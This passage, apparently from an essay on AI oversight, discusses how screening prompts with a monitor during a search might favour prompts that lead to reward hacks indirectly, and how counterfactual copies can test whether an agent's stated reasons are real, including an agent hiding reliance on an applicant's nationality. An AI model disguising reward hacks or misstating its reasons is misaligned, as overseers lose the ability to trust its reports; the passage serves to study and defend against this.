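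Readable prompts could be vulnerable to the same pressure. Biddulph and Carroll edited theirs only after the search had finished, so the search didn't favor prompts that disguised a hack. If developers rejected every prompt that a monitor flagged during the search, the surviving prompts might be those that lead to hacks indirectly, like the one with the pseudoscientific jargon. This is an inference, since the researchers didn't try rejecting prompts during the search.

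Explanations are a safer basis for reward if the overseer rewards claims for surviving tests, for example by a critic, rather than for sounding convincing. A different test is needed to check whether a stated reason is the agent's real one. Suppose an agent designing an aeroplane says it must ask the bolt supplier about tempering because one joint will get very hot. The overseer could give a copy of the agent the same design with a cool joint. If the copy still asked the question but gave a different reason, the heat was probably not the real reason. This test works only on reasons the agent states. If a summary of a loan application depends on the applicant's nationality and the agent doesn't say so, someone has to think of changing the nationality to discover it.
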